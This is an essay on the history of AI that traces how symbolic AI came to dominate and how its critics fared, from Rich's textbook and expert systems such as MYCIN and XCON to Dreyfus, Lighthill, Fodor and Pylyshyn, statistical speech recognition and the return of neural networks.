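Wooldridge (2022), an AI researcher who learned the subject from Rich's book, checked his old textbooks for neural networks and found that they largely omitted the topic. The third volume of the *Handbook of Artificial Intelligence* (1982) did cover perceptrons, but only as a technique for recognising patterns. Many courses still follow Rich's order of topics, which starts with search and game playing and leaves learning until near the end.

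These books reached a fast-growing audience. American universities awarded 2,388 bachelor's degrees in computer science in 1970–71 and 15,121 ten years later. Most of the departments awarding these degrees had no famous AI laboratory, and Haigh thinks such departments probably followed the ACM's model curricula most closely. The 1978 version recommended an AI course on knowledge representation, search and system architecture. *How AI Works* includes a recollection of such teaching from the late 1980s, when neural networks were considered "likely to be marginally useful, at best".

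The textbooks reflected a consensus their authors already held, but they made it harder to question. A student in 1965 could have heard Rosenblatt and Minsky argue in person, but by 1980 a student would probably have learned at most that something called a perceptron had once existed.

### What counted as AI

Rich's verdict on neural networks was roughly true of AI as her colleagues defined it, but less true of engineering, where telephone modems already used Widrow's learning rule for a single unit. Because that work was signal processing, its success did not count as evidence for neural networks as an approach to AI.

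The definition had narrowed in stages. Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman left neural networks out of *Computers and Thought* (1963), the most important early collection of AI papers, because they considered progress in that area "barely discernible". Ten years later the main international AI conference decided not to accept papers on pattern recognition. According to Olazaran, most of the few people still working on neural networks in the 1970s moved towards psychology and neuroscience. Others worked in engineering schools and called their subject pattern recognition or machine learning.

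A poll of AI researchers can show growing agreement without anyone changing their mind, if people in the minority no longer count as AI researchers. Suppose 100 people work on machine intelligence, 60 with symbols and 40 with networks or statistics. A poll of all of them would find 60 percent in favour of symbols. If 35 of the 40 then take jobs in other departments and stop calling their work AI, a poll of AI researchers would find 60 out of 65 in favour, or 92 percent.

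The leaders of the field seem to have made this mistake themselves. When Newell and Simon (1976) wrote that their hypothesis about symbols had no specific competitors, they discussed only two older schools of psychology, behaviourism and Gestalt theory, and rejected both as too vague to show how a mind could handle a complex task. That criticism was fair to those schools, but it would have been a poor one of neural networks, which researchers had specified closely enough to build in hardware.

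Every field has to draw a boundary somewhere, and leaving AI did not stop people from working on neural networks and may even have given them some freedom. The main harm was that symbolic researchers had no reason to reconsider their approach when results appeared in other departments under other names.

### Programs that worked

There was also an intellectual case for symbolic AI, which got stronger in the 1970s. The first symbolic programs applied general methods of reasoning to puzzles, games and theorems. These methods worked poorly on larger problems because the number of possible steps grew too fast for any computer to search. Researchers concluded that people can search less because they know more. Rich wrote that one of the field's "few hard and fast results" was that intelligence requires knowledge.

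This conclusion put learning second. Minsky wrote in 1968, in a passage that Olazaran quotes, that "we have agreed to set aside the problem of acquiring knowledge" until researchers better understood how to represent and use it. This order made sense if people could supply the knowledge by hand in the meantime, but it postponed work on learning, which neural networks were designed to do.

The most admired demonstration was SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote at MIT for his 1971 thesis. It simulated a table of coloured blocks and a robot arm, and a user could type commands and questions in ordinary English. Winograd wrote a small program for each verb, so understanding "pick up" and carrying it out were closely connected. SHRDLU could do things that no neural network of the time came close to doing. It could correctly answer whether any object was larger than all the pyramids but narrower than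 whatever it rested on, explain its own actions, and work out what the word "it" referred to.

Minsky's laboratory explained in its *Artificial Intelligence Progress Report* that it considered such miniature worlds better for research than the older puzzles and games. Researchers hoped the techniques would extend to larger worlds, but they did not. Winograd later said that he had carefully scripted the famous dialogue and that the program was never robust, even in its world of blocks.

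MYCIN, a Stanford expert system from the 1970s, was better evidence because its designers tested it against people. It recommended drugs for serious infections by chaining together several hundred rules. One rule was roughly that if a patient has bacteria in the blood, the sample came from a normally sterile site, and the bacteria probably entered through the gut, then there is fairly good evidence that they are *Bacteroides*.

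An early evaluation of MYCIN was hard to interpret, partly because it was not blinded, as *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* explains. In the second test, Yu, Fagan and colleagues asked eight specialists to judge treatments for ten cases of meningitis without knowing which were MYCIN's (*Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer*, 1979). The specialists found MYCIN's choices acceptable 65 percent of the time, compared with 62.5 percent for the best of the nine human prescribers. Each prescriber received 80 judgements, so the gap was only two judgements, far too small to show that MYCIN was better. But matching experienced doctors was remarkable for a program of the 1970s.

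XCON, the program that configured orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), showed that expert systems could also make money. DEC had already tried and failed to write a conventional program for the job. According to Communications of the ACM, DEC said XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* puts the figure for XCON alone at $25 million. By 1989 DEC employed 59 technical staff to maintain its expert systems. Even at a generous $100,000 each, they would have cost about $6 million a year, so the systems probably paid for themselves several times over.

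But XCON was given too much weight as evidence. Time reports that for several years companies had no other expert system in commercial use by which to judge the technology. XCON's task was also unusually suitable, because DEC's own engineers had designed the parts and could say which ones fitted together. People usually cannot explain how they recognise a face or follow a conversation.

### Every failure as a missing fact

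The way people built expert systems affected how they understood errors. A "knowledge engineer" interviewed an expert, turned the answers into rules and ran the program on test cases. When it got one wrong, the engineer traced the chain of rules that had led to the mistake and asked the expert what to change. The procedure worked well, and it was attractive partly because every mistake had an identifiable cause. But that cause was always a wrong or missing rule, so nothing in the procedure could have led an engineer to conclude that rules were the wrong way to do the job.

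The field as a whole reasoned in much the same way. An essay published by Solar Protocol traces expert systems partly to "consistent disappointment" with rule-bound reasoning. Feigenbaum and others took this disappointment to show that programs needed more of what experts know. Expert systems then proved brittle, meaning that a small change in practice or a case just outside their subject could make them useless. MYCIN, for example, had rules about bacteria but none about what a hospital is or what dying is. The obvious remedy was to give programs common sense as well, which Lenat started Cyc to do.

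Cyc was an extreme application of the argument that symbolic programs failed because they lacked knowledge. By that argument, if Cyc misunderstood a story about a funeral, it probably needed more knowledge about funerals. Cyc now has more than 60,000 times as many rules as XCON had at first. Haigh suggests that the plan failed partly because no one could keep so much knowledge consistent. If so, adding more knowledge could make the problem worse.

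Researchers had some grounds for continuing, because new rules fixed errors, often within a day. But they mostly lacked a way to tell whether the errors were running out. If a program is getting close to common sense, each new story should require fewer new rules than the last. If the hundredth story about funerals needs as many as the first, missing rules are not the only problem. Lenat's forecast was unusual in naming a point at which the program should start to learn for itself, so its failure to do so counted as evidence.

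Slow progress also had a ready explanation. Newell and Simon wrote that the main limits so far had been modest resources and the effort each new system required, and that any limits to the symbolic approach itself "have not yet become apparent".

AI researchers were less patient with neural networks than with symbolic AI, and most had dismissed them after the failures of the 1960s. Textbook authors kept presenting SHRDLU as a model for students even after it failed to extend beyond its simulated world of blocks. The difference in treatment was partly fair, since SHRDLU had done something impressive. But researchers attributed symbolic AI's failures to how little of it they had built, while treating the failures of neural networks as faults of the method itself.

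### Growth in the 1970s

A serious crisis might have forced the field to reconsider, and Garvey argues that AI had one in the 1970s, its first winter, after ARPA lost patience with broken promises. The roboticist Hans Moravec remembered researchers with contracts worth two million dollars a year losing almost all of that money. Feigenbaum called the period the "end of Eden".

According to Haigh, membership in the ACM's AI group grew from 1,241 in 1973 to about 3,500 in 1978, which is difficult to reconcile with a general AI winter. Between 1969 and 1978, the group grew almost sixfold while the ACM as a whole grew by less than half, so the growth of computing alone does not explain the increase. By 1978, one in eleven ACM members belonged to the group.

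Membership is a rough measure, because joining an interest group takes much less commitment than doing research. The group's bulletin later described the American AI community as a few prominent sites, many small ones, and people scattered across other fields who thought AI might be relevant to them.

According to the National Academies, ARPA's funding for Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford did not "even diminish much" after 1969, although the agency demanded more reports and more tangible results. Robotics was the clearest loser, especially at SRI, after James Lighthill's critical 1973 report in Britain prompted an American review. Moravec and Feigenbaum were probably right that life at the top laboratories became less comfortable. But the pressure was to produce practical applications, and expert systems were the closest AI had come to that.

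A larger field could in principle have been better at spotting its own mistakes, but that depends on how independently its members formed their opinions. Suppose each expert's estimate has an average squared error of σ², and the errors of any two experts have a correlation of ρ, so that ρ is 0 if their mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. If the experts have no shared bias beyond this correlation, the average of n estimates has an expected squared error of:

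σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If people's errors were unrelated, growth from 1,241 to 3,500 people would have cut the variance of their average error by almost two thirds. If the correlation between any two people's errors, ρ, is 0.5, the variance falls only from 0.5004σ² to 0.5001σ², where σ² is the variance of one person's error. Two people with unrelated errors would do just as well, with 0.5σ². Nobody measured ρ for AI researchers in the 1970s, but people who learned from the same few books and teachers would have had many correlated errors, mistakes that came from shared assumptions, training or evidence.

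At least 64 percent of the AI group's members in 1978 had joined within the previous five years. Most of them therefore came to AI after Rosenblatt's death, when the dispute over perceptrons was already over. Over the next decade, people who entered the field learned much about expert systems that the founders had not known, including how much work they take to maintain. That made them better judges of what symbolic programs could do. But few had trained a neural network, so when they agreed that neural networks were a dead end, they were mostly repeating what they had learned as students.

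## Who disagreed, and what did they get right and wrong?

Symbolic AI had critics throughout its years of dominance, some of them inside the field. Most claimed both that symbolic programs would fail at certain things and that something else would do better. They were often right about the failures but wrong about the alternative.

### Dreyfus on what people cannot write down

The best-known critic was Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at the same university as Minsky and Papert. Dreyfus (1965) argued in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* that AI researchers kept mistaking success on easy problems for a first step towards hard ones. One hard problem was betting on a horse race. A program might do fairly well using each horse's age, jockey and past results, but the outcome may depend on a horse's allergy to some plant, or on a recent quarrel between a jockey and an owner, and nobody can list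 all such facts in advance. A program would never finish if it checked every possibly relevant fact, but with a fixed list it would sometimes miss the fact that mattered. Dreyfus thought that people avoid this problem by keeping such possibilities at the edge of awareness until one becomes important.

He saw a similar problem in language. A word's meaning depends on its context, but the context consists of other words, so a program that needs exact meanings can't determine the meaning of one word without first determining the meanings of the others.

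Dreyfus used these arguments to make forecasts specific enough to check. He expected digital computers to do well at rote association, such as word-by-word translation, and at simple formal tasks, such as draughts, logic and reading typed pages. He expected little from them at chess, Go and other formal problems too large to search completely. He listed "None" as the kind of program that would work for riddles, natural language and distorted patterns.

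Most of this held up as a criticism of symbolic AI. Programs with hand-written rules never became good at everyday language or at recognising varied patterns. But Dreyfus was wrong about chess. He wrote that no program could play even amateur chess, relying partly on a program that had lost to a ten-year-old in 1960. A newer program then beat him, as Papert (1968) pointed out in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, mostly by the kind of search that Dreyfus had expected to stop producing progress.

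Papert's memo was the most detailed reply from the majority. Its best objection was that Dreyfus drew conclusions about all digital computers from what Papert called "the puny machines of the first decade". Even if the failures of the 1960s showed that certain tasks were beyond those computers, a machine with a thousand or a million times the capacity might still manage them. Papert also complained that Dreyfus treated difficulties Newell and Simon had reported in particular programs as obstacles for every possible program. Both objections were fair, but neither explains how a symbolic program could work out which facts matter in a horse race.

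Dreyfus's alternative held up less well than his criticism. In the short run he wanted people and computers to work together, and in the long run he wanted machines that were not digital. Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed old AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, reads him more charitably and thinks he used "digital computer" loosely to mean a computer with a symbolic program. Some passages support this, but in one footnote Dreyfus insists that machines for informal tasks "could not be digital computers". He accepted that a digital computer could in principle simulate the physical processes in a brain, but dismissed the idea because it would take too long. Today's neural networks run on digital chips and simulate something far simpler than a brain. He was closer to right when he noted that people learn informal skills from examples and not from rules.

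Dreyfus (1972), in *What Computers Can't Do*, traced the symbolic programme back to Plato, who held that cooks who work by taste have no real knowledge because they cannot state what they do as explicit instructions. Dreyfus thought this skill was real knowledge, and that people have it because their bodies cope with their surroundings without analysing them. The computer scientist Anthony Oettinger wrote in the preface that Dreyfus saw computers as limited more "by having no body" than by being mindless. Dreyfus's claim about skill has held up better than his claim about bodies. Large language models have picked up a great deal of skill that nobody wrote down as rules, but they learned it mostly from text, without a body.

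### Lighthill and the combinatorial explosion

James Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge and an outsider to AI, spent two months reading about the field for Britain's Science Research Council. The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) contains his criticism and several replies. He blamed much of the field's disappointment on the combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in the number of possibilities as a problem gets larger. If a program has ten options at each step, there are 10¹⁰ possible sequences of ten steps and 10²⁰ of twenty, so a computer a thousand times faster can look only three steps further ahead.

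Programs avoided the explosion, in his view, only when people gave them detailed knowledge of one narrow problem. He therefore credited the programmers with most of the intelligence. He also made some forecasts:

- Machine recognition of handwritten characters "appears completely out of reach".
- Machines can learn to recognise words only from tiny vocabularies, such as the ten digits.
- General systems that learn from a large body of knowledge are unrealistic in the twentieth century. (He gave this as the usual conclusion of people who had studied the work.)
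- Within 25 years, AI will break up into specialised fields with closer ties to their applications than to each other.

Lighthill's last two predictions did well. According to Communications of the ACM, two general conferences had once dominated AI, but by the early 2010s researchers had spread over about a dozen specialist ones. His first two predictions failed within the 25 years his forecast covered. Banks had machines that read handwritten cheques from 1996, and by 1984 IBM's speech group had a system with a vocabulary of five thousand words.

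Both of those systems learned from examples, which suggests where Lighthill's reasoning went wrong. He had found a real limit on search and treated it as a limit on learning too. The explosion is a problem for programs that have to search through combinations. A network with 20,000 weights and ten possible settings for each has 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ combinations, but instead of searching them, backpropagation calculates which way to adjust each weight, so the work for each example grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights.

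He proposed supporting practical automation and computer models of the nervous system, and expected little from the general AI research in between. AI's successes over the next few decades did come from specialised work. But he also suspected that software might never match the brain's ability to organise itself, which would have been a poor reason to neglect research on learning.

Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at the University of Sussex, replied that general research had produced most of the field's useful ideas. He called Lighthill's pessimism about large bodies of knowledge "almost an act of faith", since nobody yet knew how far good rules of thumb could cut down a search. This was reasonable, but his example of progress has held up less well. He praised programs that applied knowledge of three-dimensional objects to pictures, and contrasted them with crude earlier methods that divided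 up a space whose dimensions were features of the picture. The last layer of a modern image classifier divides up a feature space in roughly this way, after the earlier layers have learned which features to use.

McCarthy's reply, *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, had a similar mix of strengths and weaknesses. He pointed out that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning and had developed rules of thumb to reduce it. He then listed the field's real faults, including an attraction to elegant mathematics. Control theory and statistical decision theory, he wrote, had "turned out to have little relevance to AI". But control engineers had already worked out most of the mathematics of backpropagation, and statistics was about to transform speech recognition. McCarthy understood the state of symbolic AI much better than Lighthill did, but this did not make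 him a better judge of the alternatives.

### Critics who built something else

Some dissenters spent more time building systems than arguing. In Olazaran's account of scientific disputes, the losers can accept the winning view or carry on in isolation and hope to reopen the question. Dreyfus and Dreyfus, in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, name Stephen Grossberg, James Anderson and Teuvo Kohonen among the few who carried on with neural networks after 1970. These researchers shared Rosenblatt's bet that it is easier to build a system that learns a behaviour than to specify the behaviour first.

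That bet is the clearest success among the dissents, because it was right about both what was wrong with symbolic AI and what would replace it. But it was a bet on a broad approach, and someone who had backed a particular network in 1975 would probably have been wrong. The networks behind today's AI train by backpropagation, not by the methods for which Grossberg and Kohonen are best known.

Judea Pearl objected in the 1980s to how symbolic programs handled uncertainty. Logic deals in statements that are certainly true or false, and expert systems that did attach degrees of confidence to their conclusions calculated them by fairly arbitrary rules. A small example shows why this matters. Suppose that rain and a lawn sprinkler each have a 20 percent chance of having wetted the grass overnight, independently of each other, and that nothing else could have done so. The chance of wet grass is:

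1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36

If the grass is wet, the probability of rain rises to 0.2/0.36, or about 56 percent. If we then learn that the sprinkler was on, it falls back to 20 percent. A rule such as "if the grass is wet, then it probably rained" provides no natural way to withdraw the conclusion when another explanation turns up. Pearl's networks do this automatically because they represent which causes could have produced each observation.

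Pearl's criticism held up. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, said that leading researchers from both the logical and the neural-network camps took up probability within a few years. His alternative lasted less well as a general design for AI. Pearl wanted people to specify how causes and effects are connected, but most current systems learn their connections from data, and he has criticised them as "just fitting a curve to data". His methods remain important for working out causes, in social science as well as in computing.

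Rodney Brooks, a robot builder at MIT, criticized giving robots a central model of the world. SRI's Shakey built such a model from its sensor readings, used it to plan a route, and then tried to follow the plan. From the mid-1980s, Brooks argued that insects move fluidly with tiny brains, and that robots should likewise react directly to their surroundings. He was right that the older method was slow and fragile, and his alternative partly worked. By the early 2000s, millions of robot vacuum cleaners from iRobot, which he had founded with his students, were following walls and crossing floors. But his approach did not lead to language or abstract reasoning, and iRobot itself later sold vacuum cleaners that build maps of the house.

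Hans Moravec thought that the main shortage was computing power. He estimated the computing power of the brain and extended the trend in hardware to see when machines would reach it. The majority mostly thought the main shortage was ideas. McCarthy said in 1977 that AI needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first. In 1961 Minsky had even thought it possible, though doubtful, that the IBM 704 could match people in fairly broad areas with more memory. Muehlhauser notes that a Samsung Galaxy S6 phone is 2.9 million times faster than the IBM 704.

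Moravec was right that AI was badly short of computing power, and many of his colleagues underrated the shortage. But more power would not have made Cyc succeed, because it needed rules that no processor could supply. Extra power helped neural networks so much because their training method could use it. Moravec's argument is better as a criticism than as a forecast of which method would succeed, because it left open what the computers should run.

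### Does thought need symbols?

The majority also had a serious argument that neural networks could never explain thinking. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn made it in 1988, two years after the paper that revived interest in backpropagation. In *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate*, Chauvet (2018) places the exchange that followed in a series of similar disputes.

They began with the claim that anyone who can think "John loves Mary" can also think "Mary loves John". Nobody seems to have one ability without the other, and in this sense thought is systematic. Symbolic AI has a simple explanation. If the first thought has the form loves(John, Mary), a mind that can combine its three parts in this way can also form loves(Mary, John).

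A neural network could have a unit that switches on for "John loves Mary" but none for "Mary loves John". Designers could add the missing unit, but nothing about neural networks requires them to. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that a network without structured representations could represent both sentences in every such pair only by luck. A network that had structured representations, and processed them according to their structure, would in their view be a symbolic system built from simple units. Those units would matter to a psychologist about as much as a computer's wiring matters to someone studying its software.

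Paul Smolensky, a leading connectionist, replied that this conflated two kinds of knowledge. People state some knowledge in words and rules so that they can share and check it, and consciously following such rules does look like manipulating symbols. But most skill and intuition work at a lower level, where no single unit stands for anything as familiar as "John". On this view, symbols are a useful approximate description of what a network does, much as "pressure" describes what many molecules do.

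He also showed how a network could represent structure without separate symbols. In a very simplified version of his scheme, John is the number 2 and Mary is 5. The role of lover is the pair (0.6, 0.8) and the role of loved one is (0.8, −0.6). To represent a thought, the network multiplies each person by their role and adds the results:

John loves Mary: 2 × (0.6, 0.8) + 5 × (0.8, −0.6) = (5.2, −1.4)

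Mary loves John: 5 × (0.6, 0.8) + 2 × (0.8, −0.6) = (4.6, 2.8)

Neither 5.2 nor −1.4 stands for John, but the network can still compute who the lover is. Multiplying the first pair, (5.2, −1.4), by the lover role, (0.6, 0.8), gives 5.2 × 0.6 − 1.4 × 0.8 = 2, which stands for John. Fodor objected that John is not a part of (5.2, −1.4) and so cannot do what a symbol does. He also objected that nothing forces a network to use such a scheme.

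Large language models have settled the practical side of this argument. They handle "Mary loves John" as easily as "John loves Mary", and they write working computer programs, in which swapping two names can ruin the result. They learned to do this by adjusting weights, without anyone building in symbols. Fodor and Pylyshyn had specifically advised researchers to drop the idea that all learning works that way, so anyone who took their paper as a forecast about engineering would have been badly misled.

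The philosophical dispute is harder to settle. A defender of Fodor and Pylyshyn can say that language models must have learned to implement symbols, as the two said a successful network would have to. That may be true, and researchers can look for such structures. But if every successful network is assumed to contain a hidden symbol system, no network could count against the argument. Fodor and Pylyshyn also wanted an explanation of why thought is systematic, one in which a mind could not have turned out otherwise. Language models don't provide one, since they are systematic at least partly because they trained on an enormous amount of systematic text. It is not obvious that people provide one either, since they also learn from systematic speech.

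### The dissenters who are easy to forget

Most of these critics are famous partly because later events supported them, while other critics have been forgotten. In 1961 the librarian Mortimer Taube published one of the first critiques of AI, arguing that Gödel's incompleteness theorem rules out machine intelligence. The theorem shows that any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic leaves some statements undecided. Muehlhauser gave up on the book after four chapters because Taube never seemed to explain why the theorem would rule out intelligence in machines but not in brains.

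Artificial life is a more instructive case, because serious people worked on it and it produced striking results. Its supporters hoped to understand living systems by building artificial ones. In the early 1990s the ecologist Tom Ray created Tierra, in which small programs copied themselves, mutated and competed for processor time and storage. Ray claimed that they evolved in the same patterns as biological populations, only much faster. In a 1996 textbook, the philosopher Andy Clark ranked artificial life beside symbolic AI and connectionism as one of the three main approaches to AI. It then fizzled out as a discipline, although biologists still simulate living processes. Neural networks were also fairly marginal in 1996, and it would have been hard to tell whether they or artificial life had the better future.

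| Dissent | Criticism of symbolic AI | Proposed alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Taube, 1961 | Failed: would apply to brains too | Offered none of note |
| Dreyfus, 1965 and 1972 | Mostly held up, except on chess | Right about examples, wrong about digital machines and bodies |
| Lighthill, 1973 | Held up for search | Partly: specialised work did well, but he underrated learning |
| Connectionists, 1970s and 1980s | Held up | Held up as an approach, though most designs did not |
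| Moravec, 1970s and 1980s | Held up: computers were too weak | Necessary but incomplete |
| Pearl, 1980s | Held up | Lasting for causal questions, but not as the basis of most AI |
| Brooks, from the mid-1980s | Held up for robots | Worked for simple robots |
| Artificial life, 1990s | Partly: rules did miss adaptation | Faded |

The scores are rough, but the criticisms clearly did better than the alternatives. This is not very surprising, because an approach can fail in many ways and a critic has to notice only one of them, while an alternative succeeds only if nearly everything about it is right.

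The table is still biased towards success, because dissenters with no following left no record. Suppose that twenty groups of dissenters each had a 10 percent chance of being right about method. On average two would succeed, and histories written decades later would mostly be about those two. A funder who backed one of the twenty at random would have lost nine times out of ten, but a reader of those histories might conclude that the field should have listened to its dissenters. Minsky and Papert estimated that as many as a hundred groups had once worked on perceptrons, and few people could now name more than three of them.

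### Telling good dissent from bad at the time

An observer in 1975 could have rejected Taube's argument without knowing how AI would turn out, because it also seemed to rule out intelligent brains. Dreyfus and Lighthill were harder to judge. Both were outsiders who made factual mistakes, which gave AI researchers easy reasons to dismiss them.

A better approach was to look for what the critics and defenders agreed on. McCarthy thought that Lighthill had misunderstood the field, but he accepted that programs needed detailed knowledge from people and that there was no fully general way to represent it. He also came close to admitting that the field had no good account of learning when he wrote that most AI researchers wanted more progress on representation before they expected much from machines that acquire knowledge for themselves.

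Critics with different backgrounds also partly agreed. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory and attended the Dartmouth workshop, suggested in 1961 that pattern recognition and translation might need a new kind of computer, in which no single component has an easily described function. This describes a neural network fairly well. Shannon's view carried more weight than a philosopher's, but Dreyfus quoted him, so their views were not fully independent.

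The observer could not have learned from any of this what to back instead. In 1975 the evidence against neural networks looked much like the evidence against symbolic AI, because both worked on small problems and got worse on larger ones. By 1985 IBM's speech group had a statistical system that worked, which was a better clue, but an observer would have had to look outside AI to find it. The evidence justified less confidence in symbolic AI, and some money for several rivals, long before it justified choosing one of them.

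Muehlhauser tried to imagine being that observer. He had expected to side with Dreyfus's opponents, partly because he doubted that a philosopher with a dissertation on Heidegger would have much to teach AI researchers. Reading Dreyfus's 1965 paper changed his mind, and he guesses that it would have persuaded him at the time. He also thinks that if he had studied the question for less than 15 hours, mostly by talking to optimists such as Simon and Minsky, he might well have believed the hype. With more than 40 hours, he thinks he would probably have come closer to the views of sceptics such as Shannon.

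He lists good reasons to doubt this guess. He reads the paper knowing what happened over the next fifty years. At the time, he might never have opened it, or he might have found it convincing but assumed it contained a technical mistake because the experts thought so. Dreyfus's careless use of "digital computer" might also have put him off.

A reader who accepted everything Dreyfus wrote in 1965 would have been right to doubt that rules could capture everyday language, but wrong to expect computers to stay weak at chess and to look for the future of AI in non-digital machines.

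## What evidence changed the field's mind?

The critics' arguments persuaded few leading symbolic researchers. Programs that worked better had more effect and changed the field twice. Between about 1985 and 1995, speech and language researchers moved from hand-written rules to statistical methods, mostly without neural networks. Around 2012, the field moved to neural networks, which by then were often replacing other forms of machine learning rather than symbolic AI.

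### From rules to counting

IBM took up speech recognition in the 1970s because minicomputers threatened its sales, and a program that needed huge amounts of computing would give customers a reason to buy mainframes. Jelinek, who joked that the system improved every time he fired a linguist, could therefore let his group use methods that might have looked wasteful to a university laboratory.

The group treated recognition as a question of probability: given a sound, which words did the speaker most likely say? By Bayes' rule,

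P(words | sound) ∝ P(sound | words) × P(words)

The first factor on the right is how well the sound fits the words, which a program can estimate from recordings with transcripts. The second is how likely people are to say those words, which it can estimate by counting words in text. Suppose a recording fits "wreck a nice beach" slightly better than "recognise speech", with probabilities of 0.03 and 0.02, but people say "recognise speech" 50 times as often. Then "recognise speech" scores 0.02 × 50 = 1 and "wreck a nice beach" scores 0.03 × 1 = 0.03, so the program chooses "recognise speech", whose score is about 33 times as high.

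According to Communications of the ACM, the 1984 version of IBM's system needed a mainframe to work overnight on each sentence. This made it hard to demonstrate, and a visitor who compared it with a fast expert system could easily have backed the wrong method. The delay shrank as computers got cheaper. The National Academies report that James and Janet Baker, who had left IBM and later founded their own company, released a program in 1997 that took continuous dictation on a personal computer. It had a vocabulary of 23,000 words.

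The same formula works for translation if a French sentence replaces the sound. The program looks for the English sentence that is both likely in itself and likely to have the French one as its translation. It learns the second probability from texts that exist in both languages. Peter Brown and colleagues at IBM presented this approach at a conference in 1988.

That year also stands out in the best attempt to work out when the change happened. In *Studying the History of Ideas Using Topic Models*, Hall, Jurafsky and Manning analysed about 12,500 papers on language processing. Their algorithm grouped words that tend to occur in the same papers into topics, one of which contained "model", "probability", "corpus" and "statistical". They then calculated each topic's share of each year's writing. The share on probabilistic models began to rise around 1988, while the share on meaning and understanding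 fell steeply between 1978 and 2001.

Of the ten papers from 1988 that most strongly represented the new methods, six were about speech or came from people who had already published on speech, including researchers at IBM and AT&T. Speech recognition had historically been part of electrical engineering, where statistics was common. Only one of the ten appeared at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the field's main society, while five appeared at a rival conference that may have been more open to new ideas.

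Word counts don't measure what people believed, since a paper attacking statistics would also use the word "probability". But the date fits other evidence. By about 1992 statistical parsing, which works out the grammar of a sentence from probabilities, had displaced hand-written rules in mainstream language research. Four years is fast for a change of method, especially after two decades in which symbolic AI had hardly changed. The falling price of storage helped, as did an effort led by Mitch Marcus at the University of Pennsylvania to assemble a huge body of text for training.

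### What the 1986 paper showed

Neural networks were returning separately and more slowly. In 1986, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams showed that units in the middle of a network trained with backpropagation could learn useful features that nobody had specified. Backpropagation itself was not new, but Werbos's earlier thesis on it had not shown this.

A network with one input, one hidden unit and one output is small enough to train by hand. Suppose the input is 1 and the first weight, w₁, is 0, so the hidden unit's sum is 0. The unit's S-shaped curve converts that sum to an output of 0.5, and the curve's slope there is 0.25. The second weight, w₂, is 2, so the network's output is 2 × 0.5 = 1. The right answer is 0, so the error is 1.

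Backpropagation calculates how much each weight contributed to the error. Raising w₂ slightly would raise the output by 0.5 times as much, because the hidden unit's output is 0.5. A change in w₁ is multiplied by the slope of the curve and then by w₂, so its effect is 0.25 × 2 = 0.5. Both weights should therefore go down. If each changes by a tenth of the error times its effect, w₁ falls from 0 to −0.05 and w₂ from 2 to 1.95, and the output drops from 1 to about 0.95. Training repeats this many times over many examples.

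In the paper's best-known experiment, the network learned facts about two invented families, one English and one Italian, with identically shaped family trees. Given a person and a relationship, it had to name the relative. At first, each person was represented by a separate input unit that carried no information about them. After training on 100 of the 104 facts, the network also got the remaining four right. One hidden unit had come to distinguish the English family from the Italian one, another responded to a person's generation, and a third to their branch of the family.

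The network had learned the concept of "generation" without being given it, which was strong evidence against the judgement that extra layers were "sterile". A symbolic programmer would have had to think of the concept and write it into the program. But the experiment covered only 24 people, so it gave little evidence about whether the method would work on problems of practical size.

Bell Labs provided the first well-known evidence that neural networks would work on a practical problem, reading handwritten digits. The task suited them because people write each of the ten digits in many different ways, which makes rules hard to write but examples easy to collect. Yann LeCun's design also reduced the number of weights by applying the same small patch of weights all over the image, a technique called convolution. A patch of 5 by 5 pixels fits in 576 positions on a 28 by 28 image, so separate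 weights for each position would number 14,400, while a shared patch needs only 25. Bell Labs ran successful field trials before its technology went into cheque-reading machines in 1996.

By then neural networks had regained a modest place in AI. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook, which soon became standard, devoted one of its 27 chapters to them.

### Out of favour again

The revival did not last. Neural networks stayed marginal until the 2010s, according to Communications of the ACM. This time the doubters included many people in machine learning, who agreed that programs should learn from data.

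Researchers had attractive alternatives to neural networks. A support vector machine, for example, separates two classes of examples with the boundary that leaves the widest gap on each side. Its training problem has a single best solution, so it avoids the local minima that had worried Minsky. It also works well with few examples, and its theory is much tidier.

Networks with many layers should have been the most powerful, but they were very hard to train. One reason was the S-shaped curve used to compute each unit's output. Its slope is never more than 0.25, so if the weights are around 1, the error signal shrinks at least fourfold at each layer it passes back through. After eight layers, less than 1/65,000 of the signal remains, and the earliest layers hardly learn.

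In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2017) write that many researchers wrongly concluded that training a deep network from random weights was too difficult. They say the networks had really lacked labelled data and computing power. This explanation comes from the side that was proved right, and it is a bit too simple, because their own network also had better units. Each unit outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive and zero otherwise, so its slope is 1 whenever it is active. In one of their tests, a network with these units reached the same accuracy six times faster than one whose units used an S-shaped curve.

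Computer vision researchers were especially resistant to neural networks. Around 2012, the leading vision conference rejected a paper by LeCun and colleagues on the grounds that it used neural networks and so gave no insight into how to design a vision system. Most vision researchers believed that people had to design such systems carefully, using a detailed understanding of the task. They used machine learning mainly for the last step, after hand-designed procedures had picked out edges, textures and other features.

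Vision researchers' faith in hand-designed features resembled the faith in hand-written knowledge that had kept expert systems going, but the vision researchers had better evidence. In the early 2000s, most collections of labelled photographs contained at most tens of thousands of images. With so few examples, a person's knowledge of edges and textures helped a lot, and someone advising a student in 2003 could reasonably have recommended hand-designed features. The mistake was to assume that these features would still work best with a hundred times as much data.

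Hinton in Toronto, LeCun in New York, Yoshua Bengio in Montreal and Jürgen Schmidhuber in Lugano kept working on neural networks through these years, outside the traditional centres of AI. Their first big commercial breakthrough came in speech recognition. In 2009 Hinton started a summer project at Microsoft, and within months he and two students matched a recogniser that the company had been developing for more than a decade. Another of his students took the approach to Google, which soon put it on Android phones.

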